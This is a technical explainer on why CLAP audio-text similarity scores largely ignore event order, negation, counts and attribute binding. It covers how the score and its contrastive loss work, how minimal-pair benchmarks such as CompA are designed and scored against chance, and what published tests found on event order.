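# Why CLAP audio-text similarity scores miss event order, negation, counts and attribute binding

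## How a CLAP score is computed and what it can ignore

Contrastive language-audio pretraining (CLAP) trains two neural networks together, one for sound and one for text, so that a recording and a caption that describes it receive similar vectors (lists of numbers). The CLAP score is the cosine similarity between a clip's vector and a caption's vector. The design follows CLIP, an OpenAI model that pairs images with captions in the same way. A CLAP score takes little compute, needs no human listener and can be calculated for any caption. But it misses much of what captions mean, so two captions that name the same sounds tend to get nearly the same score, even when one fits the recording and the other describes something that never happened in it.

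The score has several uses. Search tools for sound libraries rank clips by their similarity to a typed query. Zero-shot classification turns class names into captions, such as "this is a sound of dog barking", and assigns each clip to the highest-scoring caption, without training on those classes. Evaluators of music generators use the score to judge whether the output fits the prompt, and Cheng and Lerch (2026), in *Don't CLAP*, call it the standard objective metric for that purpose. Some generators take a CLAP vector as input to specify what to generate. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *T-CLAP*, trained the text-to-audio model AudioLDM this way with three CLAP models. Developers can also use the score as a reward, which a generator is trained to increase. Martel et al. (2026), in *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, list further applications, including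 captioning and the synthesis of room acoustics.

### From a clip and a caption to one number

The two common families of models are LAION-CLAP and MS-CLAP. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) developed LAION-CLAP with LAION, a non-profit that publishes open training data, and introduced it in *Large-scale Contrastive Language-Audio Pretraining with Feature Fusion and Keyword-to-Caption Augmentation*. *CLAP* (Elizalde, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2022) describes Microsoft's original MS-CLAP, and *Natural Language Supervision for General-Purpose Audio Representations* (Elizalde, Deshmukh and Wang, 2023) describes a larger successor with different encoders.

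| Model | Audio encoder | Text encoder | Size of shared space | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-CLAP 2022 | CNN14 | BERT | 1,024 | 128,010 |
| LAION-CLAP | HTSAT | RoBERTa | 512 | up to 2.5 million |
| MS-CLAP 2023 | HTSAT-22 | GPT-2 | 1,024 | 4.6 million |

CNN14 is a convolutional network and HTSAT is a transformer, both built to classify sounds. HTSAT-22 is a version of HTSAT that Microsoft trained on 22 audio tasks. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 are language models that were trained on text alone before being paired with audio encoders.

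The audio side starts from a spectrogram, a grid of sound energy with time along one axis and frequency along the other. LAION-CLAP represents ten seconds of sound as a grid of 1,024 time steps by 64 frequency bands, so the input contains the order of events. The audio encoder condenses this grid into 768 numbers, and RoBERTa condenses the caption into another 768. The two lists come from different networks and are not directly comparable, so a small two-layer network on each side, called the projection, maps each list to 512 numbers in a shared space. (MS-CLAP 2022 uses a single linear layer on each side.) A ten-second scene with several sources therefore becomes a single vector of fixed length, as does a caption of any length.

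LAION-CLAP trains on a random ten-second chunk of any longer clip, unless it uses its optional fusion mechanism, which combines a compressed version of the whole clip with three excerpts. MS-CLAP 2022 trained on random five-second stretches, half of a typical ten-second recording.

Write $E^a$ for the audio vector and $E^t$ for the text vector. The score is then

$$s(a,t) = \frac{E^a \cdot E^t}{\lVert E^a \rVert \, \lVert E^t \rVert}$$

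The numerator multiplies the two vectors component by component and adds up the products. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. Dividing by it, a step called normalisation, makes the score depend only on the vectors' directions. The score lies between −1 and 1, and is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

A single CLAP score means little on its own. In *The Sound of Absence*, Kuan and Lee (2026) point out that raw similarities in CLAP's text space are hard to interpret because the space is anisotropic, meaning that vectors cluster in some directions and even unrelated captions can have fairly high similarity. They therefore calibrate against an unrelated caption and a paraphrase. Comparing a CLAP score with others from the same model likewise makes it easier to interpret.

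### The contrastive loss

Training works on batches of $N$ matching pairs. For each batch the model computes all $N^2$ similarities between clips and captions, of which $N$ belong to true pairs and the rest to mismatches. With $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of clip $i$ and caption $j$, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right)$$

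The first term holds a clip fixed and compares its own caption with all the captions in the batch. The second holds a caption fixed and compares clips. Each fraction is a share between 0 and 1, and the loss falls as the true pair takes a larger share. (The LAION and Microsoft papers print their formulas without the minus sign, which minimisation requires.)

The learned temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect each caption's share of the probability. Suppose a batch holds only two captions, and a clip scores 0.5 with its own and 0.4 with the other. At $\tau = 1$, the true caption gets a share of about 0.52, barely above chance. At $\tau = 0.1$ it gets 0.73, and at $\tau = 0.01$ it gets more than 0.9999, so the clip contributes almost nothing to the loss. Microsoft's papers multiply the similarities by $\tau$, while LAION's divides by it, so a high value has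 the opposite effect.

The mismatches come from the other pairs in the batch. Batches are large (768 to 4,608 pairs for LAION-CLAP, 1,536 for MS-CLAP 2023), but a random draw from a caption collection will rarely include the true caption with its two events reversed.

### The captions, and how R@K measures success

Two collections of captioned recordings dominate both training and testing. *AudioCaps* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2019) has about 46,000 captions for ten-second clips from AudioSet, a large set of labelled YouTube excerpts. Each training clip has one caption, nine words long on average, and each test clip has five captions. The annotators were shown AudioSet's labels as hints and could watch the video when the sound alone was too hard to identify. *Clotho* (Drossos, Lipping and Virtanen, 2019) has 4,981 clips of 15 to 30 seconds from the sound-sharing site Freesound, each with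 five captions of eight to twenty words. Its annotators were given only the audio.

LAION-Audio-630K is much bigger and rougher. It holds 633,526 pairs and 4,325 hours of sound from eight sources. About four fifths of the pairs come from Freesound, and for several of the smaller sources the "caption" is just the filename. To reach 2.5 million samples, Wu, Chen and colleagues added AudioSet, which has labels but no sentences, and used a language model to turn the labels into captions. The quality of these captions varies. From a list that included "washing machine door", "drop lid close" and "thud", the model produced a sentence in which someone "thuds the lid of a washing machine after an impact with metal", although the labels didn't give the order of events.

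Researchers usually test a trained model on retrieval. *Audio Retrieval with Natural Language Queries* (2021) proposed benchmarks for this on AudioCaps and Clotho. In text-to-audio retrieval, the tester embeds a caption and every clip in the test pool, then ranks the clips by their similarity to the caption. Recall at K (R@K) is the share of queries whose true match is among the K most similar items. If a clip has five captions, each one is a separate query. In audio-to-text retrieval, the clip is the query, and only the highest-ranked of its five captions counts.

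One version of LAION-CLAP ranks the correct AudioCaps clip first for 36.1% of captions and in the top ten for 83.9%. On Clotho, the figures are 16.1% and 51.1%. *Audio-text Retrieval in Context* (2022) uses 816 test clips for AudioCaps and 1,045 for Clotho. In pools of that size, random ranking would put the correct clip in the top ten for about 1% of captions, so these results are strong. But the model was also trained on the training portions of both collections, so the test clips and captions are similar in kind to its training data.

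R@K also depends on what else is in the pool. If only one clip contains both a goat and a helicopter, a model can find it from those two words and ignore the rest of the sentence. In *Audio-Text Models Do Not Yet Leverage Natural Language*, Wu, Nieto and colleagues (2023) trained a retrieval model of the same general kind once on full captions and once on captions stripped to nouns and verbs, then queried both versions with full captions. R@10 on AudioCaps was 0.798 for the first and 0.796 for the second. On Clotho, the stripped version did slightly better, 0.524 against 0.505. They suggest that the model may rely on keywords, or that the test captions may be too simple to need anything more. Under either explanation, a high R@K is not evidence that the model uses sentence structure.

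### Order, negation, count and binding

Event order, negation, counts and attribute binding are each easiest to see in a minimal pair, two captions that differ only in the property being tested.

Event order is the most obvious thing a CLAP score can ignore. Yuan and colleagues contrast "A dog barking followed by a man speaking" with the same two events in reverse. The sounds are the same, but a listener could easily tell the recordings apart.

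For negation, Kuan and Lee contrast "a sound of cat meowing" with "no cat meowing sound". Negation matters in practice for queries such as "rain without thunder", where a search that returns thunderstorms has failed.

Count means how many sources there are or how often something happens. Microsoft's 2022 paper used the prompt "[number between 0 - 10] persons speaking" to estimate the number of speakers in a recording, so "two persons speaking" and "five persons speaking" are a convenient pair of prompts that differ only in the number.

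Attribute binding means linking a quality to the right source. Cheng and Lerch give the example of "a distorted guitar over a clean piano" and "a clean guitar over a distorted piano", which use the same words in a different order.

### A scorer that only adds

Bag-of-words scoring judges a caption by which words it contains, regardless of their order. The simplest version gives every word a fixed vector, adds up the vectors of the words in the caption, and normalises the sum. For example, let dog = (1,0,0) and car = (0,1,0), and let words like "a", "and" and "then" be zero. Assume an ideal audio encoder that maps a recording of a dog to (1,0,0) and a recording of a car to (0,1,0).

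"Dog then car" adds up to (1,1,0), which normalises to roughly (0.71, 0.71, 0). "Car then dog" gives the same vector because addition does not depend on order. The two captions therefore get the same score for any recording, however good the audio encoder is.

Giving order words their own vectors does not help. Let before = (0,0,1) and after = (0,0,−1). "Dog before car" and "car before dog" both sum to (1,1,1), so their cosine is 1 even though their meanings are opposite. "Car after dog" means the same as "dog before car", but it sums to (1,1,−1), and the cosine between the two is only 0.33. Changing the order word does change the score, but the caption with the same meaning scores lower than the one with the opposite meaning.

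Negation causes a more damaging error, because a search for "no dog" ranks the dog recording first. With no = (0,0,1), "no dog" becomes (1,0,1), or (0.71, 0, 0.71) after normalisation, which scores 0.71 against the dog recording and 0 against the car recording. No other vector for "no" can make "no dog" favour the car recording and also make "no car" favour the dog recording. For "no dog" to favour the car recording, the second component of "no" has to exceed the first by more than 1, but for "no car" to favour the dog recording, the first has to exceed the second by more than 1.

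Normalisation discards absolute counts and keeps only proportions. "Dog dog dog" adds up to (3,0,0), and dividing by the length of 3 gives (1,0,0), the same vector as a single dog. "Dog dog car" gives (0.89, 0.45, 0), which is closer to dog than to car, but four dogs with two cars give the same vector. Number words would add vectors of their own, but "three dogs and one car" would still match "one dog and three cars" if singular and plural share a vector.

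Swapping adjectives produces the same tie as swapping events. "Loud dog, quiet car" and "quiet dog, loud car" are sums of the same four terms, whatever vectors "loud" and "quiet" have.

This idealisation is a baseline for comparing real models, whose encoders work differently. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 are transformers, in which a word's representation depends on its position and the words around it, so a reversed caption can get a different vector. Elizalde and colleagues (2023) suggest that using GPT-2, with the vector at a final end-of-text marker representing the whole sentence, forces their model to emphasise word order. They offer this as a hypothesis about why GPT-2 did better than RoBERTa on average, but none of their 26 evaluation tasks isolates word order.

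Real text encoders behave fairly similarly to the toy. Cheng and Lerch measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between captions in four contrastive music-text models, including LAION-CLAP and MS-CLAP 2023. Swapping the two instruments in a caption moved its vector by a median of 0.007 to 0.030, depending on the model. A paraphrase that kept the meaning moved it by 0.062 to 0.122, and captions of other recordings were 0.37 to 0.71 away. As in the before-and-after example, rearranging the same words to change the meaning moved the vector less than rewording the caption did. Kuan and Lee tested negated queries on five LAION-CLAP checkpoints. They removed "no" and the function words, leaving only the sounds mentioned, and found an average similarity of 0.82 between the full and reduced queries.

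After a swap, the distance is exactly zero in the toy example but small in the real models, and a small distance still permits a correct ranking. For vectors of length 1, if two captions are a cosine distance $d$ apart, their scores against the same recording can differ by up to $\sqrt{2d}$, which is between 0.12 and 0.24 for Cheng and Lerch's medians. A difference of that size is ample to rank the right caption first, provided the audio vector is closer to that caption's vector than to the other's, and only a test with recordings can establish whether it is.

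## How to build a test and read its result

Testing whether a CLAP score responds to structure requires captions that differ only in structure and a recording that matches each one. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced such a test for models that match images with text. Each of its 400 items has two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order. *CompA* (Ghosh, Seth and colleagues, 2023) applied this design to sound, with 400 items on the order of events (CompA-order) and 200 on which quality or source belongs to which sound (CompA-attribute).

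### From one property to four similarities

The tester first chooses one property to vary, such as the order of two events, and keeps everything else fixed. Shuffling the words at random is unreliable because many shuffles don't change the meaning. Cheng and Lerch give the example of "lo-fi C minor beat" and "C minor lo-fi beat".

The next step is to write the minimal pairs. One item in CompA-order pairs "The growl of a tiger succeeded by human conversation" with a version that swaps the two events.

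Each caption then needs a recording that fits it and does not fit the other caption. Ghosh and colleagues searched the part of AudioSet with time-stamped labels. After a filter narrowed the search, annotators picked clips in which the same two events happen in opposite orders, cut out the relevant segments and wrote the captions. Background noise could stay if it didn't obscure the two events. A second annotator then reviewed each item.

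Testers can also make the recordings. Cheng and Lerch made two mixes of a song from its separate instrument tracks, silencing a different instrument for the first five seconds of each. In either case, both events must fall within the sound that the audio encoder receives.

The last steps are to compute the similarity of every recording with every caption, which gives four scores for two pairs, and to compare the results with chance. A simpler design uses one recording per item and checks whether its own caption scores higher than the altered one, so chance is 50%. Cheng and Lerch used this design for 400 unedited music excerpts, but its results can more easily mislead, as explained below.

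### The three scores

Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of recording $i$ and caption $j$, so that $s_{11}$ and $s_{22}$ belong to the true pairs. Ghosh and colleagues took three scores over from Winoground:

- An item counts towards the **text score** if each recording is closer to its own caption: $s_{11} > s_{12}$ and $s_{22} > s_{21}$.
- It counts towards the **audio score** (the image score in Winoground) if each caption is closer to its own recording: $s_{11} > s_{21}$ and $s_{22} > s_{12}$.
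- It counts towards the **group score** if all four inequalities hold.

Each item passes or fails as a whole, and the benchmark result is the share that pass. Comparing papers requires checking their definitions, because *Why is Winoground Hard?* (Diwan, Berry and colleagues, 2022) uses the names "text score" and "image score" the other way round.

Here is one item with invented similarities:

| | "A dog barks, then a man speaks" | "A man speaks, then a dog barks" |
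|---|---|---|
| Recording 1: dog, then man | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Recording 2: man, then dog | 0.44 | 0.45 |

In the rows, both recordings are closer to their own captions (0.52 against 0.51 for recording 1, and 0.45 against 0.44 for recording 2), so the item passes on text. In the columns, the first caption is closer to its own recording (0.52 against 0.44), but the second is closer to the wrong one (0.51 against 0.45), so the item fails on audio. It therefore fails on the group score too, although three of the four comparisons were correct.

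The audio score is the more relevant of the two for search and for ranking a generator's outputs, because both tasks compare recordings against a fixed caption. If the model gets that comparison wrong, a search for "a man speaks, then a dog barks" would return the recording in which the dog comes first.

### What a guesser would score

If a model assigned similarities at random, each of the two inequalities in the text score would hold half the time. The inequalities are independent because they involve four different numbers, so the chance level is 1/4. The chance level for the audio score is also 1/4, for the same reason.

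The group score reuses the same four numbers and requires both true pairs to score higher than both false ones. By chance, any two of the four numbers are equally likely to be the highest two, and there are six ways to choose two from four, so the chance level is 1/6, or 16.67%. It is not 1/16, because the inequalities share numbers and so are not independent.

CompA-order is more complicated because 100 of its 400 items have a third recording, in which the two events overlap, and a third caption to go with it. Each of the three recordings must now be closest to the right one of three captions, which a guesser achieves with probability $(1/3)^3 = 1/27$. For the whole benchmark, chance on the text score is

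$$0.75 \times \tfrac{1}{4} + 0.25 \times \tfrac{1}{27} = 0.197$$

and the audio score has the same value. Ghosh and colleagues list 19.70% for both, but for the group score they list 16.67%, which is correct only for items with two pairs. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, prove that chance on the group score with $k$ pairs is $(k-1)!/(2k-1)!$, or 1/60 for three pairs. The right baseline for CompA-order is therefore $0.75 \times 1/6 + 0.25 \times 1/60$, about 12.9%. The correction makes no difference to the verdict on LAION-CLAP, whose group score of 5.5% is below both figures, but a model that scored 15% would be above chance and the published baseline would put it below.

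### Why an insensitive model falls below chance

On Winoground, Thrush and colleagues found that CLIP had a text score of 30.75%, an image score of 10.50% and a group score of 8.00%. None of the models they tested reached the 25% chance level on the image score, while people scored 88.50%. Newer models show the same pattern. In *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025), the image-text model SigLIP 2 scores 37.25% on text and 13.25% on images. *AQAScore* (2026) reports that text scores on CompA are generally higher than audio scores for every model tested, including audio language models, which take sound as input and answer in text.

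A model can score far below chance just by ignoring word order, without having learned a wrong rule. Suppose a model gives both captions in an item the same vector. Whichever recording is closer to the first caption is then also closer to the second, so one of the two audio comparisons is right and the other is wrong. Accuracy over single comparisons is 50%, the same as guessing, but the model never gets both comparisons in an item right, so its audio score is 0.

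Real captions get slightly different vectors. Let $h_1 = s_{11} - s_{12}$ and $h_2 = s_{22} - s_{21}$ be the margins by which the right caption beats the wrong one for each recording, and let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be each recording's average similarity to the two captions. Substituting these into the inequalities for the audio score gives a single condition:

$$\frac{h_1 + h_2}{2} > |m_1 - m_2|$$

A pair passes the audio score only if its average margin exceeds the gap between the two recordings' overall scores. Any difference between the recordings can cause that gap, such as a clearer bark or less background traffic. In the table above, the average margin is 0.01 and the gap is 0.07. The text score requires only that both margins are positive, however small they are. If the margins are tiny and their signs are random and independent, the text score stays at 25% while the audio score approaches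 zero.

The text score can also fall well below 25%. If the two recordings get nearly the same vector, the same caption scores higher with both. The text score stays near 25% only if the recordings' vectors differ enough, which is more likely for two separate field recordings than for two edits of the same material.

The chance level for the audio score depends on the angle between the two caption vectors. If all vectors have length 1, the model passes when the difference between the two recording vectors, $a_1 - a_2$, points towards the first caption (a positive dot product with its vector) and away from the second (a negative dot product). In the plane containing both caption vectors, the directions that meet both conditions form a wedge as wide as the angle $\theta$ between the captions. If the difference points in a random direction, the chance of passing is therefore $\theta/360°$, which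 gives the usual 1/4 for captions at right angles. Cheng and Lerch's median distances for swapped captions, 0.007 to 0.030, correspond to angles of about 7 to 14 degrees, so a model insensitive to the swap would have an audio score of about 2% to 4%. The random direction is a simplifying assumption, but it implies that an audio score of 10% may reflect some sensitivity to structure even though it is far below 25%.

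Zhu and colleagues argue that the group score understates models' ability. They propose GroupMatch, which counts an item as correct if the true pairing has the higher total similarity. With two pairs, the condition is $s_{11} + s_{22} > s_{12} + s_{21}$, or $h_1 + h_2 > 0$. The gap between recordings cancels out, and chance accuracy is 1/2. A version of CLIP that scores 7.25% on Winoground's group score gets 60% on GroupMatch, so its similarities carry some information about structure. The item in the table would also pass, with a total of 0.97 for the true pairing and 0.95 for the swapped one.

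But GroupMatch relies on knowing that each recording belongs to exactly one of the captions. That information isn't available in a search tool or in a reward that scores one clip against one prompt. GroupMatch is useful for diagnosing a model, but the audio score is closer to how people use the model.

### Why ordinary retrieval tests miss the problem

Ghosh and colleagues shuffled the words in AudioCaps and Clotho captions and ran the usual retrieval tests with CLAP. On average, R@1 fell by only 0.04 and R@10 by 0.03. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) had earlier tested image-text models on retrieval with shuffled captions.

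The result depends on the test collections as well as the model. Ghosh and colleagues counted the distinct nouns in each caption and concluded that most test clips contain a single acoustic event, so those clips can't test event order. *Audio-text Retrieval in Context* reports that only a small fraction of captions in either collection contain time adverbials, and that 94% of those words don't indicate a distinct sequence. In "A woman talks nearby as water pours", for example, neither sound comes first.

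R@K is lenient even when the pool contains a minimal pair. Diwan and colleagues searched a pool of all 800 Winoground images with each caption. CLIP ranked the right image in its top ten for 81.3% of captions, although its image score on the same material is about 10%. As they note, a model can succeed at any K above 1 by returning both images of the pair, so only R@1 requires it to choose between them.

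*ReasonAudio* (2026) tests retrieval from a large collection with queries that depend on negation, order, overlap or duration, or on several of these at once. It uses both synthetic and natural audio.

### Wrong captions that give themselves away

In a one-recording test, a model may be able to spot the wrong caption without using the recording. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed this for image benchmarks that used simple rules to create wrong captions, such as "The grass is eating the horse". Two text-only models, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that checks grammar, beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of ten benchmark tasks.

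To fix this, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write fluent, sensible wrong captions and had people remove any that were true of the image. They then discarded items until the plausibility and grammar models gave the higher score to the right caption no more often than to the wrong one. They left out negation because "no" or "not" would always mark the wrong caption. A test of negation therefore needs items in which the negated caption is the right one.

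Music captions can also reveal the right answer. Cheng and Lerch gave Qwen2-Audio, an audio language model, both captions for each item without the audio. It picked the right one 68.2% of the time when the captions differed in timbre, 67.9% when they differed in which instrument had the melody, and 57.3% when they differed in which instrument entered first. Across all items, it was right 64.4% of the time without the audio and 68.1% with it, so most of its apparent skill came from the text.

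To separate the two influences, they split the items by whether the text-only choice had been right. On the melody items, Qwen2-Audio with sound scored 86% where the text-only choice was right and 42% where it was wrong. They call the average of the two, 64%, prior-balanced accuracy. On timbre the two scores were nearly equal (65% and 62%), so the audio did contribute a little there. The four contrastive models' choices had little or no relation to Qwen2-Audio's text-only choices, so a text shortcut does not explain their results on this test.

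When each item has two recordings, a model can't score well by always preferring the more natural caption. That caption is right for one recording and wrong for the other, so the model gets 50% of single comparisons right and no credit on the text score. CompA's design includes this protection.

### Awkward wording

Reordering a caption's words often produces a sentence that nobody would write, such as "A music box ticks a tune and a clock plays" in CompA-attribute. Some CompA-attribute captions also contain spelling mistakes. A model that fails on such an item may have been thrown off by the odd phrasing or spelling rather than by attribute binding.

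Diwan and colleagues checked Winoground for problems of this kind and found captions with unusual wording ("the water rests below the sail" for a picture of a boat), images in which the decisive detail was tiny or blurred, and captions that arguably fit both images. Only 171 of the 400 items were free of such complications and tested composition directly. CLIP still scored poorly on those 171, so faulty items don't explain its failure, but they do make the overall score harder to interpret.

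Testers can write every caption in two formats, a strict template and a more natural sentence, as Cheng and Lerch did. This reduces the risk of measuring a reaction to one phrasing. Testers can also give the items to people. Human group scores are 87.4% on CompA-order and 79.8% on CompA-attribute, so people also miss about a fifth of the attribute items, and 100% is not a realistic ceiling for a model.

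The items with three pairs in CompA-order have a different flaw. The third caption cannot use the same words as the other two because it describes overlapping events, as in the tiger growling "amidst" the conversation. A bag-of-words scorer could use that word to pick out the third caption, but it still couldn't tell the other two apart.

### Confounds in the recordings

More than 90% of the audio in CompA comes from AudioSet. For some attribute items, the annotators found no real recording with the attributes swapped, so they generated one with WavJourney, a system that composes audio using a language model. An item can then contain one real and one synthetic recording. If CLAP generally gives synthetic audio lower similarities, the gap $|m_1 - m_2|$ widens and the audio score drops for reasons unrelated to binding. In a test with only one caption and two recordings, the same bias could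 instead raise the score if the synthetic recording were usually the wrong answer.

Splicing the same two sounds together in both orders keeps other differences between the two clips small. The splice may leave a click or an abrupt silence, so both versions need the same fades and pause. Edited audio may also be unlike anything in a model's training data. After correction for the text shortcut, Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on order of entry was 65% on Cheng and Lerch's real recordings but 53.7%, close to chance, on their edited mixes. Cheng and Lerch say the muting could explain the drop. Testers should use both kinds of recording if they can, and treat a result that appears in only one of them with caution.

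### How many items are enough

If the true rate is 25%, the sampling error on 200 items is about ±6 percentage points at 95% confidence. On the 400 items of CompA-order, it is about ±4 points. LAION-CLAP's text score on CompA-order is 24.0%, which is 4.3 points above the correct chance rate of 19.7% and so barely outside the sampling error. Compared with the familiar 25%, the same score would wrongly appear to be below chance.

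The margins in CompA's tables are much smaller, some below 0.1 points. They are given with averages over three runs with different random seeds, so they reflect variation between runs but not the uncertainty from having only a few hundred items.

For single comparisons with a chance level of 50%, a test needs about 400 independent comparisons to reduce the margin of error to five percentage points and about 2,400 to reduce it to two. Testing several models on several properties also produces some good results by chance, so Cheng and Lerch apply a Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. Comparisons from the same item are not independent, because a model that ignores word order always gets exactly one of the two audio comparisons right. The sample size in these calculations should therefore be the number of items.

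## Event order: what the tests found

Wu and colleagues were the first to show clearly that audio-text models ignore event order. They built a retrieval model similar to the leading entries in a 2022 competition on searching audio with text. Its text encoder is RoBERTa-Large, and its audio encoder is a convolutional network whose output the model averages over time, a step called pooling. They trained the model on about 123,000 audio-text pairs from AudioCaps, Clotho and two other collections.

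This pooled model did about as well when trained on only nouns and verbs as when trained on full captions. On a newer Clotho test set, it did better with only nouns and verbs, with an R@10 of 0.506 against 0.477. Simple test captions could explain that result, so Wu and colleagues also rewrote captions to change the order of events.

### Rewritten captions

Wu and colleagues replaced "then" with "as" in 1,205 test captions, so that the captions described successive sounds as simultaneous. When they searched for the original recordings with the altered captions, R@10 fell only from 0.863 to 0.844. Replacing "as" with "then" in 1,640 other captions lowered it from 0.822 to 0.819. They conclude that the model cannot capture simultaneity.

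The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. The search pool did not include the same scene with different timing, so even a model that handled "then" perfectly could have found the right clip from its sounds alone.

Next, they swapped the clauses on either side of "before", "after", "then" or "followed by" in the test captions containing those words, which reversed the order of events. "Two cars drive past before a distant semi truck honks" became a caption in which the truck honks first. This time they measured R@1, which is stricter. The pooled model did marginally better with the reversed captions than with the originals.

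The pool was no harder than before, but Wu and colleagues also ran a second model for comparison. It encodes the recording in one-second chunks and passes the sequence, with position markers, to a small two-layer transformer. Another small transformer does the same for the caption's words. These transformers replace the pooled model's averaging and projection layers. Reversing the clauses lowered the Transformer version's R@1 by 27 points. The test could therefore detect sensitivity to order, and the pooled model showed none.

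A third test used 176 captions, half with "before" and half with "after". Wu and colleagues swapped the two words and counted how often the recording was closer to the original caption than to the altered one. The pooled model was correct about 50% of the time, the same as chance. The Transformer version reached 55%, which they describe as moderately better than random. But the sampling error on 176 items is about ±7 percentage points, so this result could also be due to chance.

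The same model reacted strongly to reversed clauses but only weakly to a swapped preposition, possibly because it had learned a simpler rule, that the sound mentioned first happens first. Reversing the clauses changes which sound is mentioned first, but replacing "before" with "after" does not. The rule also works for most captions in the clause test, since "then" and "followed by" make up about nine tenths of the order words in it.

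Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it is compatible with the shortage of training examples they suspected. "Before" appears in 1,036 training captions and "after" in 1,071, while "then" and "followed by" each appear in more than 8,000. With so few "after" captions, a model that relied on the order of mention would rarely have been wrong in training. A test of event order should therefore include captions such as "a man speaks after a dog barks", in which the order of mention differs from the order of events.

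### Training on spliced recordings

To test whether more examples would help, Wu and colleagues made 50,000 new training pairs. For each pair, they picked two AudioCaps captions at random, joined them with "before" or "after", and spliced their recordings in the order the new caption described, with a one-second crossfade. They then retrained both models on the original data plus the new pairs.

The Transformer version's score on the before/after test rose by 13 points to about 68%, a gain well outside the sampling error. The pooled model scored 51%. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the pooled design is inherently limited. That is plausible, because averaging over time gives nearly the same result for a dog followed by a car as for a car followed by a dog. Better captions cannot fix this if the audio vector does not contain the order.

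But the Transformer version was worse at ordinary retrieval. Before the spliced pairs were added, its R@10 was 0.685 on AudioCaps and 0.414 on Clotho, against 0.798 and 0.505 for the pooled model. Adding the pairs narrowed the gap, raising the Transformer version to 0.730 and 0.425 and lowering the pooled model to 0.790 and 0.500. Wu and colleagues suggest that the Transformer version may still have been undertrained, and that the standard test sets contain too few ordered captions for it to benefit. A developer who chose between the two models by R@10 would have picked the pooled model, which could not distinguish "before" from "after".

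### CompA-order

The CLAP models in common use have different encoders from Wu and colleagues' models. LAION-CLAP's audio encoder, for example, is itself a transformer. CompA-order tests LAION-CLAP and the original MS-CLAP directly, using the pairs of AudioSet recordings described in the previous section.

Four annotators with research experience in audio prepared 100 items each. Human speech is by far the most common sound, followed by background noises such as rumbling, then birds and land animals. Ghosh and colleagues asked the annotators for varied captions. These contain 21 different prepositions and phrasings such as "preceding", "prior to" and "soon after joined by", so a model can't pass by learning one template.

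*AQAScore* provides an independent check, with results for five LAION-CLAP checkpoints trained on different mixtures of data. The table gives all scores in per cent and uses the corrected chance level for the group score.

| | Text score | Audio score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.6 | 91.2 | 87.4 |
| Chance | 19.7 | 19.7 | 12.9 |
| MS-CLAP 2022 | 22.8 | 8.35 | 4.7 |
| LAION-CLAP | 24.0 | 9.25 | 5.5 |
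| Five LAION-CLAP checkpoints in *AQAScore* | 14.75 to 21.5 | 4.5 to 9.25 | 1.75 to 4.5 |

People found it about equally easy to choose a caption for a recording and a recording for a caption. LAION-CLAP's text score is close to chance and its audio score is less than half of chance, as expected of a model that is insensitive to order.

The second set of measurements did not reproduce LAION-CLAP's small excess over chance in text score. The best of the five checkpoints scored 21.5%, which is within the sampling error of chance (19.7%). Two others, at 14.75% and 15.25%, were below chance by slightly more than the sampling error. Scores can fall below chance when the same caption scores higher with both recordings.

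The audio score is harder to interpret. If every item had two pairs, the previous section's estimate for an insensitive model ($\theta/360°$) would turn a score of 9.25% into an angle of about 33 degrees between an item's two captions, or a cosine distance of 0.16. The swapped music captions that Cheng and Lerch measured were much closer together, with median distances of 0.030 or less. Either reversing a caption in CompA-order moves its vector several times as far, or LAION-CLAP is slightly sensitive to order. Measuring the distances between CompA's captions would show which is true, but the answer matters little for anyone who wants to use the score, because either way the model matches all the recordings in an item to the right captions less than one time in ten.

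Ghosh and colleagues also trained a CLAP in the ordinary way, with a different text encoder and about 108,000 captions based on time-stamped labels. Its text score of 33.75% is well above chance, so contrastive training can teach a model something about order, but its audio score of 15.75% is still below chance. Their fine-tuned model, CompA-CLAP, does better and belongs with the other retrained models. Automatic systems can also solve many of the items. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an audio language model, had a group score of 45.75% when *AQAScore* tested it.

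### Order tests from 2025 and 2026

Later tests of CLAP with other recordings and captions gave similar results. In *T2A-Feedback*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) took recordings from PicoAudio, an earlier text-to-audio project, and reversed the order of events in their descriptions. CLAP scored the correct description higher in 49.6% of 450 two-event cases. In an earlier test by Yuan and colleagues, LAION-CLAP chose the right caption 56.2% of the time and MS-CLAP 45.7%.

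Cheng and Lerch tested the order in which instruments enter. Their 300 pairs of edited mixes give 600 comparisons, one per mix, in which the mix must score higher with its own caption than with the caption for the reverse order. They tested the two CLAP models and two contrastive models trained for music, MuQ-MuLan and CLaMP 3.

| Test | Model | Comparisons | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues: "before" exchanged with "after" | Pooled model | 176 | about 50% |
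| Wang and colleagues: two events reversed | CLAP | 450 | 49.6% |
| Wang and colleagues: three events reversed | CLAP | 200 | 53.7% |
| Cheng and Lerch: which instrument enters first | LAION-CLAP | 600 | 50.8% |
| | MS-CLAP 2023 | 600 | 53.8% |
| | MuQ-MuLan | 600 | 49.7% |
| | CLaMP 3 | 600 | 52.7% |

All of these are close to the chance level of 50%. MS-CLAP 2023 comes closest to an exception, at 53.8% (95% confidence interval 49.8% to 57.8%). That interval treats the 600 comparisons as independent, but they come in pairs, two for each song. A song moves the total away from 50% only if the model gets both comparisons right or both wrong, and MS-CLAP got both right for about 23 more songs than it got both wrong. If it got one right and one wrong for most songs, this excess would be strong evidence of a slight sensitivity to order, and the published interval would be too wide, but the model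 would still be poor at judging which instrument came in first.

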